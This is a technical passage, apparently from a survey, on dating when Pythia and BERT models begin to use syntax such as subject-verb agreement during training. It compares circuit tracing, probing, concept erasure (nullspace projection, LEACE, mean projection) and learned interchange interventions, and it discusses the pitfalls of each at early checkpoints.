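Someone who thinks reliance on syntax begins at one moment could answer that only the parts changed, while the procedure stayed the same. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) reached this view in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, after studying four tasks, including agreement, across the checkpoints of Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. At each checkpoint, they looked for the smallest set of connections between heads and feed-forward layers that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance when they corrupted all the others.

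Tigges and colleagues tested the procedure on the task with the names, in which a sentence about Mary and John should end with the name mentioned only once. In Pythia-160M, a head began copying the right name after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion, near training step 14,000, and other heads took over. They worked out the finished model's procedure, which detects the repeated name, steers attention away from it and copies the other name. They then measured how much each part of the procedure contributed at earlier checkpoints. The contributions were generally above 50% and stayed steady once the circuit had formed.

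They did not run this test on agreement. For that task, they report performance, circuit size and how much the circuit's components overlap between checkpoints, so the claim that the procedure for agreement is stable remains an extrapolation. The changes in Pythia-1B are compatible with a stable procedure, because heads carry the subject's number to the verb at every checkpoint from step 1,000 on. But a procedure described so generally could hardly have changed, since, as Yao and colleagues point out, any circuit for agreement must register the subject's number, move it and choose a verb form.

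In Pythia-1B, the route by which number information reaches the verb changed in one way during training. The early heads in layer 15 read number almost entirely from the subject's position, but by the end of training L13H7 also read it from the preposition, about half as strongly as from the subject. Arora and colleagues saw the same model begin to use similar intermediate positions for other constructions, and they described this as learning in discrete stages. The added step through the preposition may explain why a preposition feature in Bayazit and colleagues' crosscoder study gained nearly all its influence on the verb late in training.

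The constant feature might instead be a direction in the model's states. In *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, Schiffman (2026) looked for small subspaces that a task depends on in six finished language models, the largest with 32 billion parameters. Subject-verb agreement depended on a single axis in each model, and the axes matched across models. Removing the axis weakened agreement, and flipping it reversed the choice of verb. Tracking such an axis through training might date the start of reliance on syntax more consistently than tracking heads, but Schiffman studied agreement only in finished models. In small transformers trained on modular addition, the subspace formed when test accuracy jumped and then grew from about 15 to 50 dimensions, so mechanisms do not always become more compact with further training.

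### Whether early agreement is syntax

A model can choose the right verb in "The keys are" by matching it to the previous word. This uses grammatical number, since changing whether the model represents "keys" as singular or plural would change the verb, but it requires no syntax. To separate out such shortcuts, Michaelov and Arnett (2025), in *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*, scored each type of sentence separately. They used ten training runs of each Pythia size from 14 million to 410 million parameters.

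When choosing between "is" and "are", the models at first almost always favored "is", the more common form. Between about steps 128 and 512, they began to match the verb to the noun just before it. Accuracy rose sharply on plural subjects when that noun was also plural, but not when it was singular, and fell sharply on singular subjects when that noun was plural. Accuracy then improved on every type of sentence.

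The table shows which sentences each strategy gets right.

| Subject | Noun before the verb | Always "is" | Match the last noun | Match the subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular | Singular | right | right | right |
| Singular | Plural | right | wrong | right |
| Plural | Singular | wrong | wrong | right |
| Plural | Plural | wrong | right | right |
| Sentences right | | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Minimal pairs right | | 0% | 0% | 100% |

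If a model switched from always choosing "is" to matching the verb to the last noun before it, its average accuracy would not change, even though it had started to use grammatical number. Its accuracy on minimal pairs would not change either, because both sentences of a pair have the same last noun before the verb.

For other verbs, the models first preferred the more common form, the plural (such as "admire"). Michaelov and Arnett suggest that models learn word frequencies first, then which words follow which, and then longer patterns. This would explain why the models began matching the last noun later for verbs like "admires", which the tokenizer splits in two, since the model has to look back two tokens to get the ending right. They measured only behaviour, call the analysis exploratory, and leave open whether the models follow such word statistics.

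The models that Yao and colleagues tested still favoured the singular verb at step 512. The disagreement may come from different sentences and verbs, but it doesn't affect their later results. Both sentences of a pair share the last noun, so a model that only matched that noun would have an agreement gap of zero. The heads that mattered at step 1,000 must therefore have carried the subject's number past the other noun. This is evidence that the models relied on more than proximity, although a model that matched the first noun of the sentence would also pass this test.

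The early stage suggests another explanation for the gap between the number probe and the model's accuracy in Pythia-410M. The steepest rise in the probe's score and the first peak in Concept Energy (the loss's sensitivity to the probe's direction) both fall in the period when the models in Michaelov and Arnett's study began to match the last noun. Since the intervening nouns in the probe's sentences always differed in number from the subject, a probe could have inferred the subject's number from the last noun. The early rise might then mark the start of real use, but of the last noun's number. In that case, the thousand-step delay would separate agreement with the last noun from agreement with the subject, not decodability from use. Testing this would require running the probe and an intervention on all four types of sentence at the same checkpoints.

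### The attractor's effect and changing causal roles

If early models make the verb agree with the last noun, changing the model's state at that noun should affect the verb strongly at first and less later in training. Dahiya and Blondin tested a version of this on sentences in which the last noun was an attractor. They replaced the state at the attractor with the state from a matched control sentence, which improved the agreement score by 0.020 at step 256 and by 0.022 at the end of training. The effect was positive at every checkpoint they tested. The attractor thus lowered the score by a small, steady amount, with no sign of a stage in which it dominated.

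This counts somewhat against an early stage of matching the last noun, but an attractor effect of the same size can matter more early in training. At step 256 the subject had almost no effect on the verb, so a small effect from the attractor could determine the model's choice of verb. The same effect matters much less in a finished model with a strong preference for the right verb.

On the task with the names, the causal role of the state at the repeated name changed during training, since replacing that state at first helped Pythia-160M and later hurt it. A random vector of the same size had almost exactly the same effects as a state from another sentence, so the effects came from losing the original state.

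The reason seems to be that two processes developed at different times. At step 2,000, some heads were already copying the repeated name, which made the answer worse. The head that later suppressed that name gave it less than 1% of its attention at step 2,000, 85% at step 3,000 and 93% at the end. When Dahiya and Blondin put this head's final weights into the model from step 2,000, the preference for the right name rose from −0.75 to 0.85 logits, about 35% of the way to its final value. On such tasks, a researcher could find a clear causal effect well before the mechanism that produces the right answer exists. Dahiya and Blondin found no such reversal for agreement, but they tested only the attractor's position, so the role of the subject's state might still have changed.

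### Suppressing syntactic attention during training

All these interventions edit a saved checkpoint. According to *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, they can show that a component matters at that point, but not that the model needed it in order to learn. A structure might lose its purpose during training, yet remain so entangled with other parts that removing it still does damage. The paper therefore intervenes on training itself, using BERT and attention heads that focus on a word's syntactic neighbours. It adds a penalty to the usual loss:

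L = L_MLM + λ Σ_i Σ_{j in D(i)} γ(i, j).

L_MLM is the ordinary loss for predicting hidden words, D(i) is the set of words that depend on word i in an automatic parse, and γ(i, j) is the largest attention weight between words i and j. A positive λ discourages attention along syntactic links, and a negative λ rewards it.

Without the penalty, the abrupt rise in syntactic attention came between about steps 20,000 and 30,000, and accuracy on BLiMP improved soon afterwards. The paper dates each event by the step t that maximises

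[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)],

where f is the measure and Δ a fixed number of steps. This is the point where the curve bends upwards most. The formula gives a date for any curve, however gradual, so the evidence that the changes were abrupt comes from the shape of the curves, which was similar in all three training runs.

The next table shows results after 100,000 steps, averaged over three runs.

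| Treatment of syntactic attention | Loss on hidden words | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.77 | 74% |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Suppressed until step 3,000 | 1.75 | 75% |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 74% |

Suppressing syntactic attention with a penalty throughout training lowered BLiMP scores by seven points, while suppressing it for only the first 3,000 steps did no harm. Longer suppression delayed and weakened the rise in syntactic attention, and when suppression lasted long enough, the rise did not happen even after the penalty ended. Models performed worst when the penalty ended around step 6,000, just as the suppressed model was finding another way to reduce its loss. A model's ability to develop syntactic attention therefore seems to depend on when during training it is allowed to.

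The conclusion in *Sudden Drops in the Loss* that the structure is necessary for grammatical capabilities is too strong. Chance on BLiMP is 50%, so the suppressed model kept about 70% of the normal model's advantage over guessing. Rewarding syntactic attention didn't improve BLiMP accuracy. The penalty may also have done harm unrelated to syntax, since a word's dependents are often right next to it and the model also needs nearby words for other predictions. Because BLiMP covers many constructions, the average doesn't show how much of the drop in accuracy was on agreement.

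### Three possible starting dates

"Starts to rely on syntax" can refer to three different events, and in Pythia's learning of agreement they come at different times.

| Meaning | Evidence in Pythia | Approximate date |
|---|---|---|
| Number first affects the verb | Models begin to match the noun just before the verb | Steps 128 to 512 |
| The effect follows the subject, not the nearest noun | Heads carry the subject's number past another noun | After step 512, and by step 1,000 in Pythia-1B |
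| The final mechanism is in place | L13H7 has the highest score in Pythia-1B | By step 18,000, though its score kept rising |

The date in the first row is based only on behaviour and would need to be confirmed by an intervention. It is also the weakest evidence that a model has learned syntax, because a model can produce the effect just by matching the previous word.

The middle row is closest to what people usually mean when they say a model has learned agreement. To date it, researchers need sentences in which the subject and the nearest noun differ in number, and they need to change the subject's number without changing the other noun. Sentences such as "The keys are", where the subject is the nearest noun, would give too early a date. Even with the right sentences, the checkpoints of Pythia-1B only place the change between steps 512 and 1,000, and they can't show how sudden it was. The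 date also applies only to agreement, since Arora and colleagues found that the mechanisms for "any" and for filler-gap dependencies appeared at different checkpoints in the same model.

The mechanism in the finished model does not reliably show when reliance on syntax began. Tracing only head L13H7 back from the finished Pythia-1B would make agreement seem to begin around step 5,000 or later. By then, the model had already been choosing the right verb in nearly all test pairs for about 3,000 steps, mainly through two other heads.

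## How far interventions at early checkpoints can be trusted

The estimate that agreement in Pythia-1B starts between steps 512 and 1,000 depends on interventions, which can mislead in either direction. If an edit misses the information the model relies on, the model seems to start using that information later than it does. If an edit damages something else, or works through a route the model never takes, use seems to start too early. Most evidence about these errors comes from fully trained models. Several of the errors are worse at early checkpoints, because the behaviour the edit should change barely exists yet.

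### Redundant copies and dropout probes

When a state encodes a property twice, a probe may read one copy and the model the other. Suppose both entries of a state are 2 after a plural subject and −2 after a singular one, and the model uses only the second entry to choose the verb. A probe with weights (1, 0) is perfectly accurate, but an edit based on it changes (2, 2) to (−2, 2), which leaves the verb plural. A probe with weights (0.5, 0.5) is equally accurate, and its edit produces (−2, −2), which makes the verb singular.

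Tucker and colleagues designed dropout probes for models that store the same information in more than one place. While the probe trains, a layer in front of it blanks out a random share of the state's entries in every batch, so the probe can't rely on a single copy. They had measured substantial duplication in BERT, where the two halves of a word's vector held an estimated 2.2 and 2.6 nats of information about parse-tree depth and the whole vector held only 2.7.

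Tucker and colleagues mainly tested a BERT model that other researchers had fine-tuned to answer questions about a passage. An earlier study with ordinary probes had found no sign that this model used syntax. They gave it prompts like "I saw the men and the women were tall. Who was tall?" If "the men and the women" is one phrase, the answer should start with "the men", and if a new clause begins after "and", it should be "the women". They trained nonlinear probes to predict either a word's depth in the parse tree or the distance between two words in it. They then changed the model's internal state by gradient descent until the probe's output matched one parse or the other.

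In layer 2, edits guided by an ordinary distance probe changed the model's answer by at most 2%. Edits guided by a probe trained with half of its input blanked out changed it by about 20%. Making the probe take redundancy into account therefore reversed the conclusion about this model. Training the ordinary distance probes for 100 passes through the data instead of 30 also increased their effect. The effects were smaller on two other kinds of ambiguity.

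Dropout also made the probes worse at predicting parse trees, so the probe with the better score was again less useful for editing. But a larger effect doesn't always mean that an edit has found more of what the model uses, because the edit may have pushed the state further from those the model normally produces. In a second experiment, on 288 questions whose answers depended on agreement, edits towards the correct parse generally improved the model's answers, which random disruption would be unlikely to do. The benefit shrank with the heaviest dropout and the longest edits, and Tucker and colleagues suspect that those states had become unnatural.

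Edits made with dropout probes shifted predicted probabilities by no more than 1% in two models trained to judge whether one sentence entails another. However, these models answered "entailment" to every test prompt, and a real effect may barely change a probability that is already near 100%. If a model gives an answer a probability of 99.9%, an edit that lowers its log odds by 1 reduces the probability only to about 99.7%. Early in training, effects could be hidden in a similar way in Pythia models that favour "is" whatever the subject.

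Redundancy may also be a bigger problem at early checkpoints. In Pythia-1B, the early agreement mechanism was spread over two leading heads and many more neurons than the final mechanism. When a mechanism is this spread out, removing one component at a time can make each look unimportant, so the components also have to be removed together.

### Erasure that removes more than the property

Amnesic probing can remove more than the target property because it erases whatever directions a probe finds, which may also encode other things. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that a probe can choose such directions even when the property's own features would let it classify every example correctly.

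In an invented example, the first entry of a noun's state encodes number, and the second encodes whether the noun refers to a person. Most plural nouns in the data refer to people and lie at (1, 1), and most singular nouns refer to things and lie at (−1, −1). A few plural nouns for things lie at (3, −1), and a few singular nouns for people lie at (−3, 1). The first entry alone separates singular from plural perfectly, and the nearest nouns are 1 away from the boundary. A classifier that weights both entries equally is also perfect, but its nearest nouns are 1.41 away. Training that maximizes the margin therefore produces the second classifier, although only the first entry encodes number.

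Projecting out the number direction turns both (1, 1) and (−1, −1) into (0, 0). Suppose the model never used number and reads only the second entry, to choose between "who" and "which". After the erasure, it can no longer make this choice for most nouns, so a researcher would wrongly conclude that it relied on number. The exceptions move to (2, −2) and (−2, 2), where number is still readable.

Kumar and colleagues tested the prediction on "clean" classifiers, trained only on examples in which the unwanted property never varied. One judged whether a sentence contradicts another, and the property to erase was the presence of negation words such as "never". Repeated nullspace projection should not have affected this classifier, but its accuracy fell to the level of guessing whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the data used for the erasure. The accuracy of two classifiers of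 Twitter posts fell below 60%. Stopping the erasure early did not solve the problem. On an artificial task, a classifier whose accuracy had only begun to drop was more sensitive to the unwanted property than before the erasure.

They conclude that amnesic probing will falsely indicate that the model uses a feature. They describe only the drop in performance, but Elazar and his co-authors also compared that drop with the effect of random erasure and tried giving the label back to the model. The random control would not catch this error, because random directions are unlikely to contain the correlated feature. Giving back the label would catch part of it, because a number label cannot tell the model whether an exceptional noun refers to a person.

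Correlated features are a particular worry near the start of training. Michaelov and Arnett suggest that models learn word frequencies before longer patterns. If a checkpoint's states mainly separate common words from rare ones, and the plural nouns in a data set are rarer, a probe for grammatical number may detect word frequency instead. Erasing that feature would then damage almost every prediction.

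### LEACE and mean projection

Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, replaced the repeated projections with a single formula. Let X be the state and Z the property's label. They prove that no linear classifier can do better than ignoring the state, under any convex loss, if and only if

E[X | Z = i] = E[X] for every label i.

For no linear classifier to beat a constant guess, all the classes must have the same average state. This condition is also sufficient if the loss is convex, as is cross-entropy, the usual loss for probes. With a convex loss, replacing every state by its class average can't increase a linear classifier's average loss. If the class averages are equal, the classifier then receives the same state for every label and can't beat a constant guess.

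Many edits make the class averages equal. LEACE is the one that changes the states least in mean squared terms:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − E[X]).

Here W rescales the states so that they vary equally in all directions, P projects onto the directions that correlate with the label in the rescaled space, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling.

The earlier three-entry example of nullspace projection shows the difference. Only the first two entries carry number, with noise variances of 1 and 4. LEACE subtracts 0.8x₁ + 0.2x₂ from each of them, leaving 0.2(x₁ − x₂) and 0.8(x₂ − x₁). Both results average zero whether the subject is singular or plural, but the difference between the entries survives. Mean projection, a simpler method, removes the component along the line between the class averages, here by subtracting (x₁ + x₂)/2 from each of the two entries. The average squared change to the state is 3.6 for LEACE,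 4.5 for mean projection and 7 for two rounds of nullspace projection, which set both entries to zero.

Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to erase 18 coarse parts of speech from BERT by removing 17 dimensions. Twenty rounds of nullspace projection removed 360 dimensions, but a classifier could still do better than always guessing the most common label. The two methods also gave different results for where BERT relies on parts of speech. LEACE did the most harm in layer 11, and nullspace projection did the most in layer 6.

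Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the amnesic probing experiment with all three methods. The table gives results for BERT with the words visible. Word accuracy before any erasure was 94.1%.

| Property | Method | Directions removed | Accuracy after erasure (%) | Accuracy after random removal (%) |
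|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | Nullspace projection | 779 | 8.7 | 4.7 |
| | Mean projection | 41 | 79.5 | 94.0 |
| | LEACE | 41 | 86.8 | 93.7 |
| Fine part of speech | Nullspace projection | 765 | 14.6 | 4.9 |
| | Mean projection | 45 | 65.4 | 93.9 |
| | LEACE | 45 | 71.0 | 94.0 |
| Coarse part of speech | Nullspace projection | 240 | 73.0 | 90.2 |
| | Mean projection | 12 | 86.9 | 94.1 |
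| | LEACE | 12 | 90.2 | 94.0 |

Nullspace projection gives no useful result for dependency labels, as in the original study. With the newer methods, erasing dependency labels does clear damage that random removal does not, so BERT's last layer probably uses them. For coarse parts of speech, the gap between erasure and random removal shrinks from 17 points to 7 with mean projection and 4 with LEACE. The original experiment seems to have got the direction of this effect right but overestimated its size.

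Dobrzeniecka and colleagues consider the two newer methods, mean projection and LEACE, comparable. They recommend starting with mean projection because it needs less computation, although outliers can distort its class averages. But for dependency labels, mean projection did about twice as much damage as LEACE. The size of an erasure effect therefore still depends on the method, so a study that tracks the effect across checkpoints should use the same method throughout.

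The tests on phrase boundaries could not be repeated because the original data were unavailable. Removing phrase-boundary information had hardly hurt BERT's predictions. This null result is probably more reliable than the positive ones, since nullspace projection tends to remove too much.

LEACE's guarantee has limits too. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that even when class averages are equal, a linear score can still be informative under AUROC, which depends on ranking. For example, suppose a score is always 0 after a plural subject, but after a singular one it is 1 nine times out of ten and −9 otherwise. Both averages are 0, so LEACE would leave the score unchanged. Yet a cut-off at 0.5 would identify the subject's number correctly 95% of the time if singular and plural subjects were equally common.

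LEACE also can't remove a property that a model stores nonlinearly. In the earlier example where the verb depends on the product of x and y, the singular and plural states already have the same average, so LEACE would change nothing. A researcher would then conclude that the model doesn't use number, even though its verb predictions depend entirely on it.

### Directions that open a dormant pathway

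Interchange interventions do not need to measure damage, because grammar predicts which way the verb should change. But a method such as DAS, which learns the direction to swap, can find one that changes the output even though the model does not ordinarily use the information it carries. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call this an interpretability illusion.

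They illustrate it with a network that copies its input x to its output. Its hidden state is (x, 0, x), and its output is 0 times the first entry, plus 2 times the second, plus the third. Only the third entry carries the signal to the output. The first entry varies with the input, but its weight of 0 means it has no effect. The second entry would affect the output if it changed, but it is 0 for every input.

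If we run the network on x = 1 but swap in the value from x = 5 along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines the two useless entries, the hidden state changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1) and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This matches the output for x = 5, although the model never sends the signal to the output through those two entries.

Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 Small on the task with the names Mary and John. Swapping all the activations of one feed-forward layer raised the model's preference for the right name by 8%, whereas swapping a single direction of those activations, learned by DAS, lowered it by 46.7%. When they removed the part of the direction that the layer's output weights ignore, the reduction fell to 13.5%, and the ignored part alone gave a reduction of 0%. Most of the effect therefore required both parts together, as in the small network.

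The result did not extend to the residual stream, where a DAS direction scored 140.7% and still scored 127.5% after the same test. Makelov and colleagues regard this direction as a faithful representation. They argue that swaps in the residual stream are less prone to the illusion, which is reassuring for CausalGym and other studies that edit the residual stream.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the definition of an illusion also covers intuitive and desirable explanations, so the proposed test can reject good ones. They attribute the illusions found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions, though they grant that the examples have advanced the field. Makelov and colleagues note that the distinction between real and illusory directions is artificial in the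 small network, because rotating the hidden state swaps their roles.

The dispute matters less if researchers compare each learned direction with a swap of the whole state. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove in *Whose Effect Is It?* that the effects of swapping perpendicular parts of a state add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of swapping all of it. A part can therefore have more effect than the whole only if swapping the rest has the opposite effect. In the earlier invented example, DAS scored 9.7 and the whole state 6, so swapping the rest alone would have scored −3.7.

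Tanyel and Ayvaz trace most of the excess to the training objective. DAS is usually trained to make the source's continuation as probable as possible, even after the edit has had the full effect of changing the input. Training it instead to match the effect of the input change removed most of the excess in the last state before the output, across fourteen models. Inside the network, the usual objective also produced effects at places where swapping the whole state had no significant effect. A researcher who uses DAS scores to date when a model starts using syntactic information could therefore find use at a position or checkpoint where swapping the model's own states makes no difference.

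Illusory directions can arise even in an untrained network, because its states already differ between "key" and "keys" and some directions in them affect the verb's logits. Suppose two such directions are perpendicular, the states for the two sentences differ only along the first, by 4, and the output changes by 1 logit for each unit along the second. Swapping along the diagonal between them changes the output by ½ × 4 × 1 = 2 logits, plus any effect of the first direction itself. This may explain why Arora and colleagues found some DAS effect at step 0.

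### Flexible maps that fit untrained networks

DAS can search only for flat subspaces, but a model may store a property in a curved or otherwise nonlinear form, so a more general search seems attractive. Both methods transform the states of the base and source sentences with an invertible map φ, exchange some of the transformed coordinates, and apply φ⁻¹ to return to an ordinary state. In DAS, φ is a rotation, while the more general search allows φ to be a deep invertible network.

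Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with no limit on φ, this method can match any algorithm to any neural network under fairly mild assumptions. The most important are that different inputs produce different states in every layer, and that for each possible output, every layer has some state that produces it. If φ can identify the input from the state and encodes how the later layers respond, it can construct a state that produces the output the algorithm requires.

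The theorem assumes a network that solves the task, but this wasn't necessary in the experiments. Sutter and colleagues used the task with the names and an algorithm with one internal variable, the order in which the names appear. Pythia-410M began to learn the task only around step 3,000, but with an eight-layer φ, interchange interventions gave the algorithm's answer almost every time at every checkpoint, including the one with random weights. Sutter and colleagues scored the maps on held-out examples, so simple memorisation of the training examples can't explain the success.

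With simpler maps, the results depended on how far training had progressed. A four-layer φ did noticeably worse at step 1,000, and one- and two-layer versions reached perfect scores only later. The accuracy of linear maps followed the model's own and came close to perfect only in the finished model. The same run could therefore yield almost any starting point for "use", depending on φ.

Choosing linear maps avoids the trivial answer by assuming that models store information linearly, which would be false for the model that multiplies x and y. Sutter and colleagues compare the problem to the old dispute over how complex a probe should be, and see no principled way to settle it.

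Learned edits are somewhat easier to trust in a finished model. The model chooses the right verb, so it must obtain the subject's number somehow, and the only question is where and in what form. If a checkpoint can't yet do the task, there is no such independent evidence that it obtains the number, so a successful edit may be due entirely to the learned map.

### Small denominators

Many measures of use divide by the strength of the behaviour, which is close to zero before a model learns it. Necessity, for example, is the fall in the agreement gap after an ablation divided by the original gap. The gap in the finished Pythia-1B is 3.48 logits, so an uncertainty of 0.04 logits in the measured gap after ablation makes necessity uncertain by about one percentage point. At a hypothetical early checkpoint with a gap of 0.05 logits, the same 0.04 would make necessity uncertain by 80 points. Sufficiency,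 which divides by the difference between the two sentences' gaps, would be uncertain by 40 points at that checkpoint, compared with less than one point in the finished model.

If the model prefers the wrong answer, the denominator is negative and the ratio can reverse its meaning. When Dahiya and Blondin replaced the state at the repeated name, the average preference for the right name went from −0.75 to 0.20 logits at step 2,000 of Pythia-160M, and from 3.79 to −0.33 in the finished model. The percentage that Makelov and colleagues use is

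1 − (preference after the edit) / (preference before it).

The normalized score calculated from these averages is 127% at step 2,000 and 109% at the end of training. Both values suggest that the edit destroyed a correct preference, but at step 2,000 it created one. The raw changes show the difference because they have opposite signs, +0.95 logits at step 2,000 and −4.12 at the end.

### Models with little to lose

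Erasure tests whether a model uses some information by removing it and measuring how far performance drops, and an early checkpoint has little performance to lose. Erasing coarse parts of speech lowered BERT's accuracy at predicting hidden words by 24 points. A checkpoint that predicts 5% of words correctly can't lose more than 5 points, however much it relies on parts of speech.

Loss has more room to change, but the same rise in loss can mean different things at different checkpoints. Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to erase part-of-speech information before every layer of four Pythia models. The loss of the 160M model rose from 0.90 to 2.79 bits per byte of text, while random erasure raised it only to 0.99. A model that ignores context and knows only how often each token occurs would score 2.66, so a checkpoint at 2.5 bits makes little use of context. A rise of 0.1 bits would be 6% of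 the distance to that baseline for the finished 160M model, but 63% for the checkpoint. Loss can also exceed the baseline, as it did for three of the four Pythia models after erasure.

Accuracy on agreement can stay the same even when an intervention has an effect. In the earlier example of a model that always prefers "is", the logit of "is" is fixed at 0, and the logit of "are" is −2 after a singular subject and −1 after a plural one. If erasing number makes both "are" logits −1.5, the model still chooses "is" every time, so its accuracy stays at 50%. The agreement gap, averaged over the two subjects, falls from 0.5 to 0, as expected if the model uses number.

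### Controls that change with the checkpoint

Random edits show how much any disturbance of the same size would affect the model, and this changes during training. Suppose random edits change the verb preference with a standard deviation of 0.01 logits at step 500 and 0.1 at the end. An edit that changes it by 0.05 logits at step 500 is five standard deviations from zero when compared with random edits at that checkpoint, but only half a standard deviation when compared with random edits to the final model. Using the final model's random edits as the control at step 500 would hide the effect, and using those from step 500 as the control for the final model would make trivial edits look important.

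The size of the edit needs the same treatment, because the states can grow during training, as they did in Xun's 12B Pythia model. Swapping in the value from the other sentence of a minimal pair avoids this problem, because the size of the edit then comes from the states themselves.

Erasers and learned directions also become outdated as the model trains. In the example where the number signal has strength 2 and the noise has variance 1, an eraser fitted when the signal pointed 45 degrees away from its current direction leaves 71% of the signal's strength. A new linear probe would still be right 92% of the time, so a null result would be little evidence about whether the model uses number.

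Erasing the same number of random directions is not enough for a fair control when testing the erasure of grammatical number. As the number signal grows from 0.1 to 2, the variance along its direction grows from 1.01 to 5, while the variance along a random direction stays at about 1. Erasing the signal therefore disturbs the state increasingly more than the random control does, even if no later layer uses the signal. Fitting the same eraser to random but consistent labels gives a more comparable control, since it also finds directions along which the states differ between words.

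### Safeguards for dating the start of use

For agreement, swaps between minimal pairs are safer than erasure at early checkpoints, because their effects have a predicted direction and the model doesn't need to perform well already. Researchers trying to date when a model starts using syntactic information could apply the following checks at every checkpoint.

1. Change "key" to "keys" in the input and measure how far the verb preference moves in logits. If it doesn't move, a learned edit that moves it shows what the network could be made to do, and is not evidence of use.
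2. Swap the whole state at the chosen position before swapping a learned direction. Treat any effect beyond the whole state's as a product of the method.
3. Refit the probe, the eraser, the learned direction and their random-label controls, and score them on nouns that did not appear in the fitting data. Run the entire procedure at step 0, and count an onset only when the effect exceeds both its control and its step-0 value by margins fixed in advance.
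4. Report changes in logits with their uncertainty, and calculate ratios only where the behavioural gap is clearly positive and much larger than that uncertainty.
5. When erasing number, check a choice that should not depend on it, such as "walked" against "talked". If that changes as much as the choice between "is" and "are", the eraser has removed something else.
6. Before accepting a null result, confirm that the same edit works at a later checkpoint, then try a dropout probe and remove the leading heads together. If the input change in the first check moves the verb but none of the edits do, the model is using number in a place or form that the edits have missed.
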